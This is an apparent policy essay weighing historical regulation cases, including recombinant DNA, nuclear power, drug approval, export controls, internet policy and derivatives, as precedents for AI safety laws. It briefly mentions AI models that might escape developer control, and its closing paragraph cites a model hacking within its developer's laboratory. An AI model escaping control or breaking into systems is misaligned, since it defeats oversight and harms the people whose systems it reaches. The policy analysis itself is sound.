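Many scientists objected that local politicians would obstruct research they didn't understand. Three years later, the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to build a plant in Cambridge, and the city decided to write rules for manufacturing too. In the clearest prediction about industry, The Harvard Crimson (1980), Harvard's student newspaper, reported that the rules could be strict enough to force Biogen and other companies out.

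The council extended the ordinance to manufacturing in 1981. Only Vellucci voted against it, because he didn't want DNA work in the city at all. Biogen stayed, and the Boston area became the world's leading centre of biotechnology. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) describes research by the historian Robin Scheffler, who argues that the rules helped. A bank lending money for a factory wants to know that the city will still allow it in ten years, and the ordinance offered some assurance of that. Biogen's lawyer had praised the "predictability" of dealing with Cambridge. When the city once mistakenly left the rules out of its published bylaws, Biogen reminded officials to put them back.

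The rules did do some harm. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who helped found Biogen, was racing the Californian company Genentech to make human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines required P4 containment for his work with human DNA, which Cambridge did not allow. In 1978 his team took its experiment to a British military laboratory, where it failed. Genentech won the race using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines didn't cover. Local opposition also drove away at least one company. The Harvard Crimson reported that Genetics Institute dropped its plan to move to neighbouring Somerville after a city official said he did not support the project. The company later moved to Cambridge.

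The ordinance probably deserves little credit for the industry's success. Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, and a second major cluster grew up around San Francisco. MIT notes that some companies looked for places with weaker rules, mostly in California. Laboratory tests showed that the risks were much lower than many people had feared, no outbreak occurred, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, so most of the Cambridge industry grew up under much lighter rules than those of 1977.

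People who call today's warnings about AI exaggerated can fairly cite this case, because the feared harm didn't appear. Supporters of regulation can cite it too, because the precaution imposed little burden when regulators could drop it once they knew more. The ordinance referred to the NIH guidelines and "any amendment thereof", so the city didn't need a new law each time the guidelines changed. Its committee still had to approve experiments that the NIH had moved to a lower level of containment.

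Of the three technologies, recombinant DNA most resembles AI. It was changing quickly, the worst harm would have fallen on people not involved in the research, and many of the warnings came from the researchers themselves. The main difference is that biologists could resolve the uncertainty by testing whether altered bacteria survived outside the laboratory and caused disease, and the bacteria didn't become more capable each year. A reassuring test result for one AI model is much weaker evidence about its successor.

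### Forecast and actual costs

Studies that compare forecast and actual costs across many rules are a better check on industry's warnings than a few famous disputes. The best known, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), examined 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. It used regulators' forecasts, not industry's, and counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later estimate. Total costs were lower than forecast for 14 of the rules and higher for only three.

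Later reviews are more mixed. Simpson reports that a 2005 study by the White House budget office found only slightly more overestimates than underestimates. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) again found mostly overestimates, but five of the six concerned efficiency standards for household appliances. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and could compare total costs for just three.

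| Review | Rules compared | Forecast too high | About right | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 11, including unclear cases | 3 |
| White House budget office, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Morgenstern, 2018, federal rules | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021, total costs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The samples overlap because the budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. EPA (2014), the agency's own follow-up work, concluded that its four case studies were too few to support broad conclusions about the agency's forecasts.

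Industry's cost forecasts tend to be less accurate than the government's. A 1997 study by the economist Hart Hodges, summarised by Simpson, examined twelve rules. Every forecast was too high, and eleven were more than double the actual cost. This is a good reason to discount, but not ignore, a company's estimate of what an AI rule would cost it.

Unexpected inventions explain many of the overestimates. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) report in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, an earlier version of the 2000 study, that industry forecast costs of up to $1,500 for each ton of sulphur dioxide that power plants had to cut. Permits to emit a ton later traded at about $150, partly because plants found they could burn much more low-sulphur coal than engineers had thought. The EPA expected most car factories to install expensive equipment to clean the fumes from their paint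 shops, but Fraas and colleagues report that the factories mostly switched to cleaner paint.

Other overestimates are less encouraging because the rules also achieved less than expected. A rule's total cost is the cost per unit of improvement multiplied by the amount of improvement, and regulators often get the amount wrong. For instance, a 1976 safety standard for coke ovens cost industry far less than forecast mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. The EPA and the federal workplace safety agency underestimated the cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it. Regulators also often soften a rule late in the process without updating the forecast, so the forecast is for a stricter rule than the one companies follow.

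If industry protests delay a rule by a few years, companies have time to find cheaper ways to comply, which can make the industry's original cost forecast too high. Harrington and colleagues point out that the cost might have been much closer to the forecast if the rule had taken effect at once. The car emission limits fit this pattern, as carmakers had several extra years to improve their converters. A low final cost is therefore weaker evidence for imposing an AI rule immediately than for announcing it well in advance.

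Cost forecasts can also be far too low, especially when a rule depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. The EPA's renewable fuel standard depended on companies soon producing large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, which they didn't. The price of the credits that fuel companies needed to comply exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%, according to Morgenstern. Developers already know how to publish a safety framework, so a forecast of what that would cost should be fairly reliable. A law requiring developers to prove that a model could never escape their control would be more like the ethanol rule, because nobody knows how to prove that.

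Simpson, an economist at the EPA, doubts that these studies establish any bias. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and the regulator correctly forecasts the average, $100 million. If the rule costs $50 million, the forecast was twice the actual cost, and if it costs $150 million, the forecast was two thirds of the actual cost. The average of those two ratios is 1.33, so an unbiased forecast looks a third too high. Using a method that avoids this problem, Simpson found no significant bias in the forecasts for 18 rules from four countries. But individual forecasts ranged from one fifth of the actual cost to eleven times the actual cost.

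The rules in these studies are also not a random sample. Researchers study the ones with good data or a surprising outcome. Rules that let companies trade permits made up eight of the 25 in the 1999 study but only a tiny fraction of American regulation. They are popular with economists, and cost forecasts for at least seven of the eight were too high. Nobody can check the forecasts for rules that the government abandoned because they looked too expensive, and some of those forecasts may have been right.

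Businesses and the Trump administration say the government usually underestimates the costs of regulation. The construction trade group AGC (2012) wrote that in its experience the EPA "consistently underestimates compliance costs". The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) cites the economist Casey Mulligan, who served in Trump's first administration. Mulligan estimated that for every dollar of cost four federal agencies reported, they left out another $16, partly because they often counted only paperwork and ignored wider economic effects.

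The retrospective studies can't refute this, because they mostly compare forecast and actual compliance spending. Both figures leave out investments that companies never made and products that never appeared. Harrington and colleagues mention economic models in which these indirect effects add 30 to 50% to the direct cost, which is far less than Mulligan's figure. But they say such models may be impossible to test.

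The cost estimates for SB 53 and similar AI rules have the same gap, since they mostly leave out the costs of delayed models and lost research. Fraas and colleagues recommend that when regulators adopt a rule, they also plan how to measure its effects. For an AI law, that could mean having developers record their release schedules and safety spending before it takes effect, so that researchers could later compare companies' plans with what they did.

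## Past disputes in which rules did hold a technology back

Opponents of AI safety rules can point to technologies that fared much worse under regulation than steamboats, cars and recombinant DNA did. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors after a decade of rising costs and tightening rules. The number of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress made companies prove that their drugs worked. American makers of encryption software and satellites lost some of their foreign customers because of export controls. The rules caused some of the damage in each case, though people still argue about how much.

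### Nuclear power

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* covers American plants begun between 1966 and 1977. Construction costs, including interest and adjusted for inflation, rose from about $700 per kilowatt of capacity for plants begun in the first two years to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. Average construction time rose from 91 months to 132. No American utility ordered a new reactor for almost 30 years after 1978.

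Safety rules multiplied during the same period. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports that the number of regulatory guides, which set out acceptable ways to design and build a reactor, rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Utilities could start building before they had finished the design, and many new requirements applied to plants already under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work, which disrupted everyone else on the site. A 1980 study found that construction workers lost almost six hours a week redoing work and another 11 waiting for materials and tools.

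The Energy Information Administration could not determine how much of the cost increase was due to the rules and how much to bad management. But it found that utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, so the rules can't explain the whole increase.

*Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, concluded that regulatory reform could address only about a third of the delays. Weak demand for electricity and trouble raising money were the largest cause, together delaying the average project by more than a year. Safety and environmental questions during licensing added about six months, and public objections added about another six.

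Ehrlich's study came out the same month as the Three Mile Island accident, so it doesn't cover the stricter rules that followed. But the industry was in trouble before then. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) report in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that utilities had already made 40% of their eventual reactor cancellations by the time of the accident.

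*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes of rising nuclear construction costs. In its model, the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in during an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The paper attributes about 30% of that increase to safety inspections and supervision that interrupted construction. About another 30% came from redesigns, some of them partly for safety, so safety's full share was probably higher.

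The 30% applies only to the containment building, which made up 3 to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, but the Institute for Progress quotes it as if it applied to whole plants. For whole plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision accounted for 72% of the cost increase between those years. New safety rules and constant redesign contributed to these indirect costs, but nobody has measured how much.

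Other countries' experience suggests that strict safety rules need not be this expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries and finds that construction cost trends varied a lot. Koomey and colleagues replied that costs in recent decades had fallen only in South Korea, where the figures were unaudited and came from the nuclear utility. They also objected that the French figures left out interest and some engineering costs, which raise the total from €73 billion to €106 billion.

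That criticism weakens the claim that France built reactors cheaply, but France clearly built them faster than the United States did. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* gives 65 to 90 months for a typical reactor in France's first large series, compared with 150 to 200 for American reactors by the late 1970s. France's single national utility ordered the same design repeatedly. Its chief executive's rule, as the Institute for Progress quotes it, was "right now, we change nothing", and the company saved its engineers' improvements for the next series.

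The American rules did fix safety gaps. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. When about half of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, the containment building kept nearly all the radiation inside. But when utilities didn't build a reactor, they often burned more coal, which is far deadlier than nuclear power. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. By the same reasoning, rules that stopped utilities from building reasonably safe reactors led to deaths.

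Nuclear regulation probably did the most damage by raising standards while plants were under construction. This still happens. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required new reactors to withstand the impact of an aircraft, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of its AP1000 design. Westinghouse had to change the containment building, and some people blame that change for delays at the two American sites where the reactor was being built.

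### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA, unless the agency objected or asked for more time. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market under the old law. Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval. The agency was supposed to decide within 180 days, but it faced no consequence if it took longer.

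Sam Peltzman, the critic of car safety standards, published the best-known estimate of the damage in 1973. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman's model, which closely matched the number of introductions before 1962, predicted 41 a year without the new law, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a collection of arguments by critics of the agency. Peltzman found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the share of ineffective ones. He estimated its net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in preventable sickness and death, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976).

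The model's obvious weakness is that it attributes everything that changed after 1962 to the law. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious anyway, and researchers may have used up the easier discoveries. Britain is a useful comparison because it did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. If the threefold fall would have happened in the United States too, the law and other purely American causes account for the remaining factor of two, which is still a large effect.

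Peltzman's finding about ineffective drugs is less convincing. He judged effectiveness largely by whether doctors kept prescribing a drug, but doctors can be wrong for years. The 1962 law made the FDA re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. It found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Patients had been paying for these, and some had presumably gone without a treatment that worked.

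The 1962 law may not have prevented another disaster like thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who think thalidomide could have passed the tests the law required.

Americans also got many drugs later than Europeans did, a delay that critics called the "drug lag". The pharmacologist William Wardell found that the number of new drugs available only in Britain was nearly four times the number available only in the United States. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and intestines, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. A delay can apparently lead to many deaths and still protect some patients from a dangerous drug.

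The FDA had a strong reason to approve drugs slowly. If it approved a harmful drug, the victims could testify before Congress, whereas people who died waiting for a good one rarely knew it existed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, said he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the FDA for failing to approve a drug.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to decide on most applications within 12 months, later cut to 10, and on the most urgent within six. Companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. The General Accounting Office reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

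Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. But deadlines may have caused problems. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove unsafe, although FDA staff disputed the data.

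Speeding up review further can bring large gains. Casey Mulligan found in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval of covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". This supports the critics' view that ordinary review is too slow, at least for drugs that many people urgently need.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. Until December 1996, the US government generally allowed companies to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. In January 1997, a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

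The government then raised the export limit to 56 bits. It allowed longer keys only if a third party held a spare key that police could obtain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001). Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength in the US, but most software companies didn't want to make two versions of a product, so the export limit also affected what they sold to Americans.

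Foreign companies took advantage of US export controls. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries, up 22% in about a year and a half. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. One German company, Brokat, offered banks better security than the export versions of Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. It grew from almost nothing to half of Europe's internet banking market in four years.

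A group that campaigned against the controls helped pay for the survey, and a count of products shows little about sales. A 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated the world market, though it likewise concluded that the controls might be discouraging companies from improving their security. The Economic Strategy Institute forecast that the policy would cost the US economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. Nobody can check that forecast, because the Clinton administration largely lifted the limits in January 2000. American companies kept their lead in software, and Brokat went bankrupt in 2001.

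The controls may have helped intelligence agencies read foreign messages for a few more years, but outsiders can't verify this. They also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-strength keys, which programmers had never removed.

The basic mistake was to restrict American companies' sales of encryption that customers could get elsewhere. The limits arguably made sense while foreign encryption was scarce or poor, which is roughly how the government defended them, but less so each year as foreign products improved.

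### Commercial satellites

The satellite controls began with a real security problem. After Chinese rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites, the satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped the Chinese work out why. Congress feared that this would also improve China's missiles. In 1998 it put commercial satellites back on the munitions list, and from March 1999 exporters needed licences from the State Department.

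The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 52% in 1999–2001 and 42% in 2002–06. The State Department denied fewer than 1% of licence applications, but companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales in four years, mainly because of licensing delays. Agreements to share technical information with a foreign customer took more than three months on average. European companies advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning free of American parts that would have brought them under the munitions rules.

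These losses are estimates by the companies, which wanted looser rules. The market share figures are also less reliable than they seem. The Space Review reports a fall from 83% to 50%, while Breaking Defense cites a fall from about 70% to less than 30% for "space commerce" as a whole. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports that in 2001 the State Department also blamed foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites.

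*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) offers the best rebuttal. The American share recovered to 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The dot-com crash had also bankrupted several American satellite companies in the early 2000s. Manufacturers record revenue when a satellite launches, usually at least three years after it is ordered, so most of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 must have been ordered before the rules changed. The rules can therefore hardly explain the first half of the fall from 63% to 42%.

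The controls still did some harm. The reported losses were about 17% of the industry's foreign sales, and even half that would be a lot to lose to slow paperwork. In return, the rules kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but nobody has measured how much they slowed China's missile programme. China found some other customers for its rockets and kept developing its own satellites.

The mistake also took 15 years to correct. The president could ease controls on most goods, but Congress had put satellites on the list by law, so only Congress could let him take them off. Congress gave him that power in a defence bill for 2013, and the government removed most commercial satellites from the list in November 2014. American companies are still not allowed to sell them to China.

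### Which AI rules share these features

| Feature that did damage | Past case | AI rules that would share it | AI rules that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must wait for approval, with no firm deadline | New drugs before 1992 | Mandatory testing or certification without a time limit | SB 53, the RAISE Act, yearly audits, the 21-day Secure AI Act |
| Standards change in the middle of a project | Nuclear power | Technical standards that a regulator can apply to models already in training | Frameworks that developers write themselves |
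| Limits on American sales of something foreigners can supply | Encryption, satellites | A ban on publishing model weights and, to a lesser extent, long release delays | Incident reports, yearly audits |
| A regulator that gets the blame for accidents but not for delay | New drugs, nuclear power | Any power to withhold approval | Duties to publish information |

The drug case is a warning for bills that make release depend on a government test, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's. Senator Warner's stronger bill is also risky because its 45-day period is a minimum. Bennet and Welch's AI Regulator Act would at least limit pauses to six months, though that is a long time in AI. Experience since 1992 suggests Congress should set a maximum review time and pay for enough reviewers to meet it. Without enough reviewers, officials facing a deadline would either approve systems carelessly or refuse them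 because they had run out of time.

Changing standards should harm AI less than they harmed nuclear power, because a model takes much less time to build. Regulators issued about 17 new guides a year between 1971 and 1978. At that rate, a reactor that took 11 years to build would have faced about 190 new guides, while a model that took six months would face about nine. AI standards may have to change faster, though, because the technology changes faster. Warner's safety board could avoid much of the problem by letting developers finish a model under the standards in force when they began training it. Some models would then be built to slightly outdated standards, which might matter a great deal if the new standard dealt with a serious danger.

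Reporting and audit laws don't resemble the encryption controls, because they don't stop American companies from selling products abroad. A ban on publishing model weights would resemble those controls closely, since customers could download a Chinese model instead. The case for such a ban would be strongest for abilities that no foreign open model yet has, and it would weaken as foreign models caught up. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* describes a 1999 bill that relied heavily on a similar test, called "foreign availability", to decide which goods should need a licence. An AI law could require such a review every six months so that restrictions didn't outlast their purpose.

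Any official who can hold back a model will face much the same incentives as the FDA did. If a model caused a disaster, people would know which official had cleared it, but few would notice if holding back a model delayed a medical discovery by a year. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because its suspensions expire unless the Commerce Department justifies them again. This protects developers from a timid or overworked regulator, but an overworked regulator could also let the suspension of a dangerous model lapse. That mistake is more serious for a model that could kill thousands of people than for a drug that doesn't work.

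## Past disputes in which the government chose not to regulate

Opponents of AI safety rules often cite the commercial internet, which American companies came to dominate after the government decided to leave it mostly unregulated. Senator Ted Cruz and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute have both held up the Clinton administration's internet policy as a model for AI. Over-the-counter derivatives are a counterexample. Congress exempted these financial contracts from most regulation in 2000, and they contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

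In both cases, Congress passed laws that kept courts or regulators from acting, so a later Congress had to undo those restrictions before it could change course.

### Internet policy in the 1990s

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. A court had earlier cleared CompuServe, which didn't moderate, so a company's safest policy was to remove nothing. Congress fixed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it lets a service remove posts in good faith without becoming liable. Federal criminal law and copyright law still apply.

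In July 1997 the Clinton White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which argued that "the private sector must continue to lead". In a directive printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), President Clinton told all federal agencies to follow the framework's principles and encourage self-regulation. Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, called the framework a government commitment not to act, according to the law firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). In a joint statement with Australia, the Clinton administration (1998) called for a "light touch", the phrase Senator Ted Cruz now uses for AI.

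There is decent evidence that these choices helped American companies. The law professor Anupam Chander argues in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American courts and legislators deliberately lowered the legal risks of running a website, while European and Asian ones didn't. Section 230 mattered most to companies like YouTube and Facebook, which could hardly have checked every post before publishing it.

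In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision could store customers' recordings on its own servers without infringing copyright. The economist Josh Lerner (2011) compared American and European investment before and after the ruling, and estimated that it led to an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion of investment in American cloud computing companies over two and a half years. The study concerns copyright rather than Section 230, and a technology trade group supported it, but it suggests that investors respond when a court removes a legal risk.

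Low taxes helped too. The economist Austan Goolsbee estimated in 2000 that collecting ordinary sales tax on online purchases could reduce the number of online buyers by up to 24%. Part of that advantage came at the expense of local shops, which had to charge the tax.

But Europe had similar rules. The EU directive of 2000 that barred prior authorisation for online services also protected websites from liability for users' posts until they learned that a post was illegal. This protection was weaker than Section 230, but the difference seems too small to explain why almost all the largest platforms are American. Anu Bradford's other explanations, such as Europe's separate markets and scarce capital, probably account for more of the American lead.

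The government also helped the internet grow through funding and regulation. The Defense Department paid for the internet's predecessor, and the National Science Foundation spent about $200 million on the main American network between 1986 and 1995. Internet start-ups had few rules to follow partly because regulators imposed many on the telephone companies that owned the wires. Those companies had to carry rivals' data services on equal terms, and from 1983 regulators exempted those services from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid. Americans could therefore stay online for hours at the price of a local call.

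### What the light touch cost later

The 1997 framework relied on companies to protect their customers' privacy. Three years later, the FTC found that in a random sample of websites that collected personal data, only about 20% followed all four basic privacy principles even partly. It asked Congress to pass a law. Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law, and in 2026 the latest bill was stuck in committee, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

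Security suffered for a related reason. Software companies can usually disclaim liability in their licences, so they bear little of the cost when someone exploits a flaw. Companies that hold other people's data also have weak incentives to protect it. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, through a flaw that Equifax could have fixed two months earlier.

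The harm to children is harder to measure. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. Those students were adults using a much simpler product than today's social media. A 2023 review by the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the whole population. Many individual teenagers could still have suffered serious harm.

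### Platform liability in 2026

Plaintiffs have recently gotten around Section 230 in court by arguing that the harm comes from a platform's design, such as endless feeds, and not from what users post. The highest court in Massachusetts accepted this argument in April, according to Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). A Los Angeles jury had already found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge upheld the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies are appealing, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

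In August a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, so companies in the thousands of pending cases can't appeal on Section 230 grounds before trial. The EFF, a digital rights group, called the result "absurd" and contrary to the law's purpose. This is a serious objection in the case of small websites, which could run out of money for lawyers before they win.

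Two weeks later, Meta settled with 51 states and territories. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if other large platforms adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The minimum averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. According to the Illinois Attorney General, Meta will also have an independent auditor for five years and change its products, including by hiding "like" counts from teenagers.

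The law could still shift back toward protecting platforms. In May the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that Section 230 protected X from claims over child pornography on the platform, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). Meta (2026) has asked the Court to decide whether Section 230 and the First Amendment protect its decisions about how to present users' posts.

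Congress has had much more trouble passing laws to protect children online in recent years than it had in the internet's early years. In June 1998 the FTC recommended a law on children's online privacy, and Congress passed one that October. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, and it still wasn't law when Cruz's Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). An earlier version passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but stalled in the House, where Republicans rewrote it at least three times, partly to help it survive lawsuits, according to The Washington Times (2026).

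In June the House passed its own bill, 267 to 117. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that the House left out the "duty of care", a general obligation to prevent certain harms to minors. Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), who wrote the original, called the result "a pale imitation" of accountability. The 1998 law was narrower. It mostly requires websites to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Lobbying explains part of the delay, and so does free speech law, because courts examine rules on what platforms show people more strictly than rules on collecting data.

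The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced with eight colleagues, would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Congress has significantly narrowed the section only once, in a 2018 law on sex trafficking. By 2021, federal prosecutors had used that law's new criminal provision in a single case.

### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Banks arrange over-the-counter derivatives privately instead of trading them on an exchange, so outsiders may not know who owes what to whom. By 1998 the amounts used to calculate payments on these contracts totaled about $29 trillion, far more than the money at risk.

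Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, when it asked for public comment in May 1998 on whether derivatives needed new rules. The request, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), proposed no new rules, but Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission objected within hours, according to the case study *Lessons Learned?*.

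Their best argument was about legal certainty. Futures traded off an exchange were generally illegal, so if the CFTC decided that these contracts were futures, courts might refuse to enforce trillions of dollars' worth of them. Officials also worried that the market "could flee to London", according to notes from a meeting that April quoted in POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*.

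The Treasury then proposed a law to stop the CFTC from acting, and Born opposed it before the Senate (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). In September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to organise a $3.6 billion rescue by private banks. Born called the near-collapse a "wakeup call" in testimony published by the CFTC (1998). Congress nevertheless froze the agency's power to write such rules for six months.

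Born left in 1999, and that November a group of senior regulators, including her successor, unanimously recommended exempting most of these contracts. Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000, which it attached to a spending bill. The act barred most federal regulation of over-the-counter derivatives and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them.

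By June 2008 the derivatives market had grown to $673 trillion. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, derivatives that covered other companies' losses on mortgage investments, without setting aside enough money to pay. When house prices fell, AIG couldn't meet its obligations, and the government committed more than $180 billion to save it.

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find the causes of the crisis. In the commission's January 2011 report, its six Democratic appointees called the 2000 act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". They said credit default swaps had encouraged reckless mortgage lending and spread the losses when borrowers stopped paying.

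The four Republican appointees disagreed. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas blamed a worldwide credit bubble and poor risk management. They rejected both "too little regulation" and "too much regulation" as explanations, noting that European countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and bank failures. Peter Wallison blamed federal housing policy and argued that credit default swaps had not spread the crisis from company to company. For instance, after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, traders settled the swaps on its debt within weeks by exchanging about $5 billion.

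The dissents make a good case that the 2000 act did not cause the crisis by itself, because the housing bubble would have burst anyway. They are less convincing on AIG, because a rule on collateral could have stopped the company from making promises it couldn't keep. But nobody knows whether Born's inquiry would have led to such a rule, and the federal regulator that already supervised AIG had missed the danger.

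The London warning can be tested, because Congress did regulate derivatives in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The American share of worldwide trading in interest-rate derivatives, the largest category, rose from about 24% in 2010 to 32% in 2019, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Other large economies had agreed to similar rules in 2009, so this doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had acted alone in 1998. The warning also left out that American taxpayers could have to pay for mistakes made abroad, as they did when they rescued AIG, which ran much of its swaps business from London.

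Regulating late was possible but slow. Some Dodd-Frank rules took a decade to take effect. One provision would have pushed certain derivatives out of banks with federal deposit insurance. The *New York Times* reported in 2013 that more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to weaken the provision reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Congress passed much the same change in 2014, again in a spending bill.

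### Which precedent AI resembles

| | Commercial internet | Over-the-counter derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Gradual, over one or two decades | Little visible harm for years, then a crisis within weeks |
| Who bore it | Mostly users, including children | Mostly people who had never traded a derivative |
| Whether it could be reversed | Platforms can change their designs, but can't recall stolen data | Employment took until 2014 to recover, and many families lost their homes for good |
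| Regulation once the industry was large | Still no general federal privacy law, though courts have begun to act | A major law within two years of the crisis, then a decade of disputes over details |

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as the internet and argue that its effects will take decades to arrive because people and companies change their habits slowly. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks AI moves too fast for that comparison to be reassuring. When House Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, he pointed out that lawmakers had stalled on social media for a decade and that the country was still dealing with the results.

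Both may be right, but about different harms. Job losses and bad medical advice depend on how quickly people adopt AI, while hacking by a model in its developer's own laboratory does not, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

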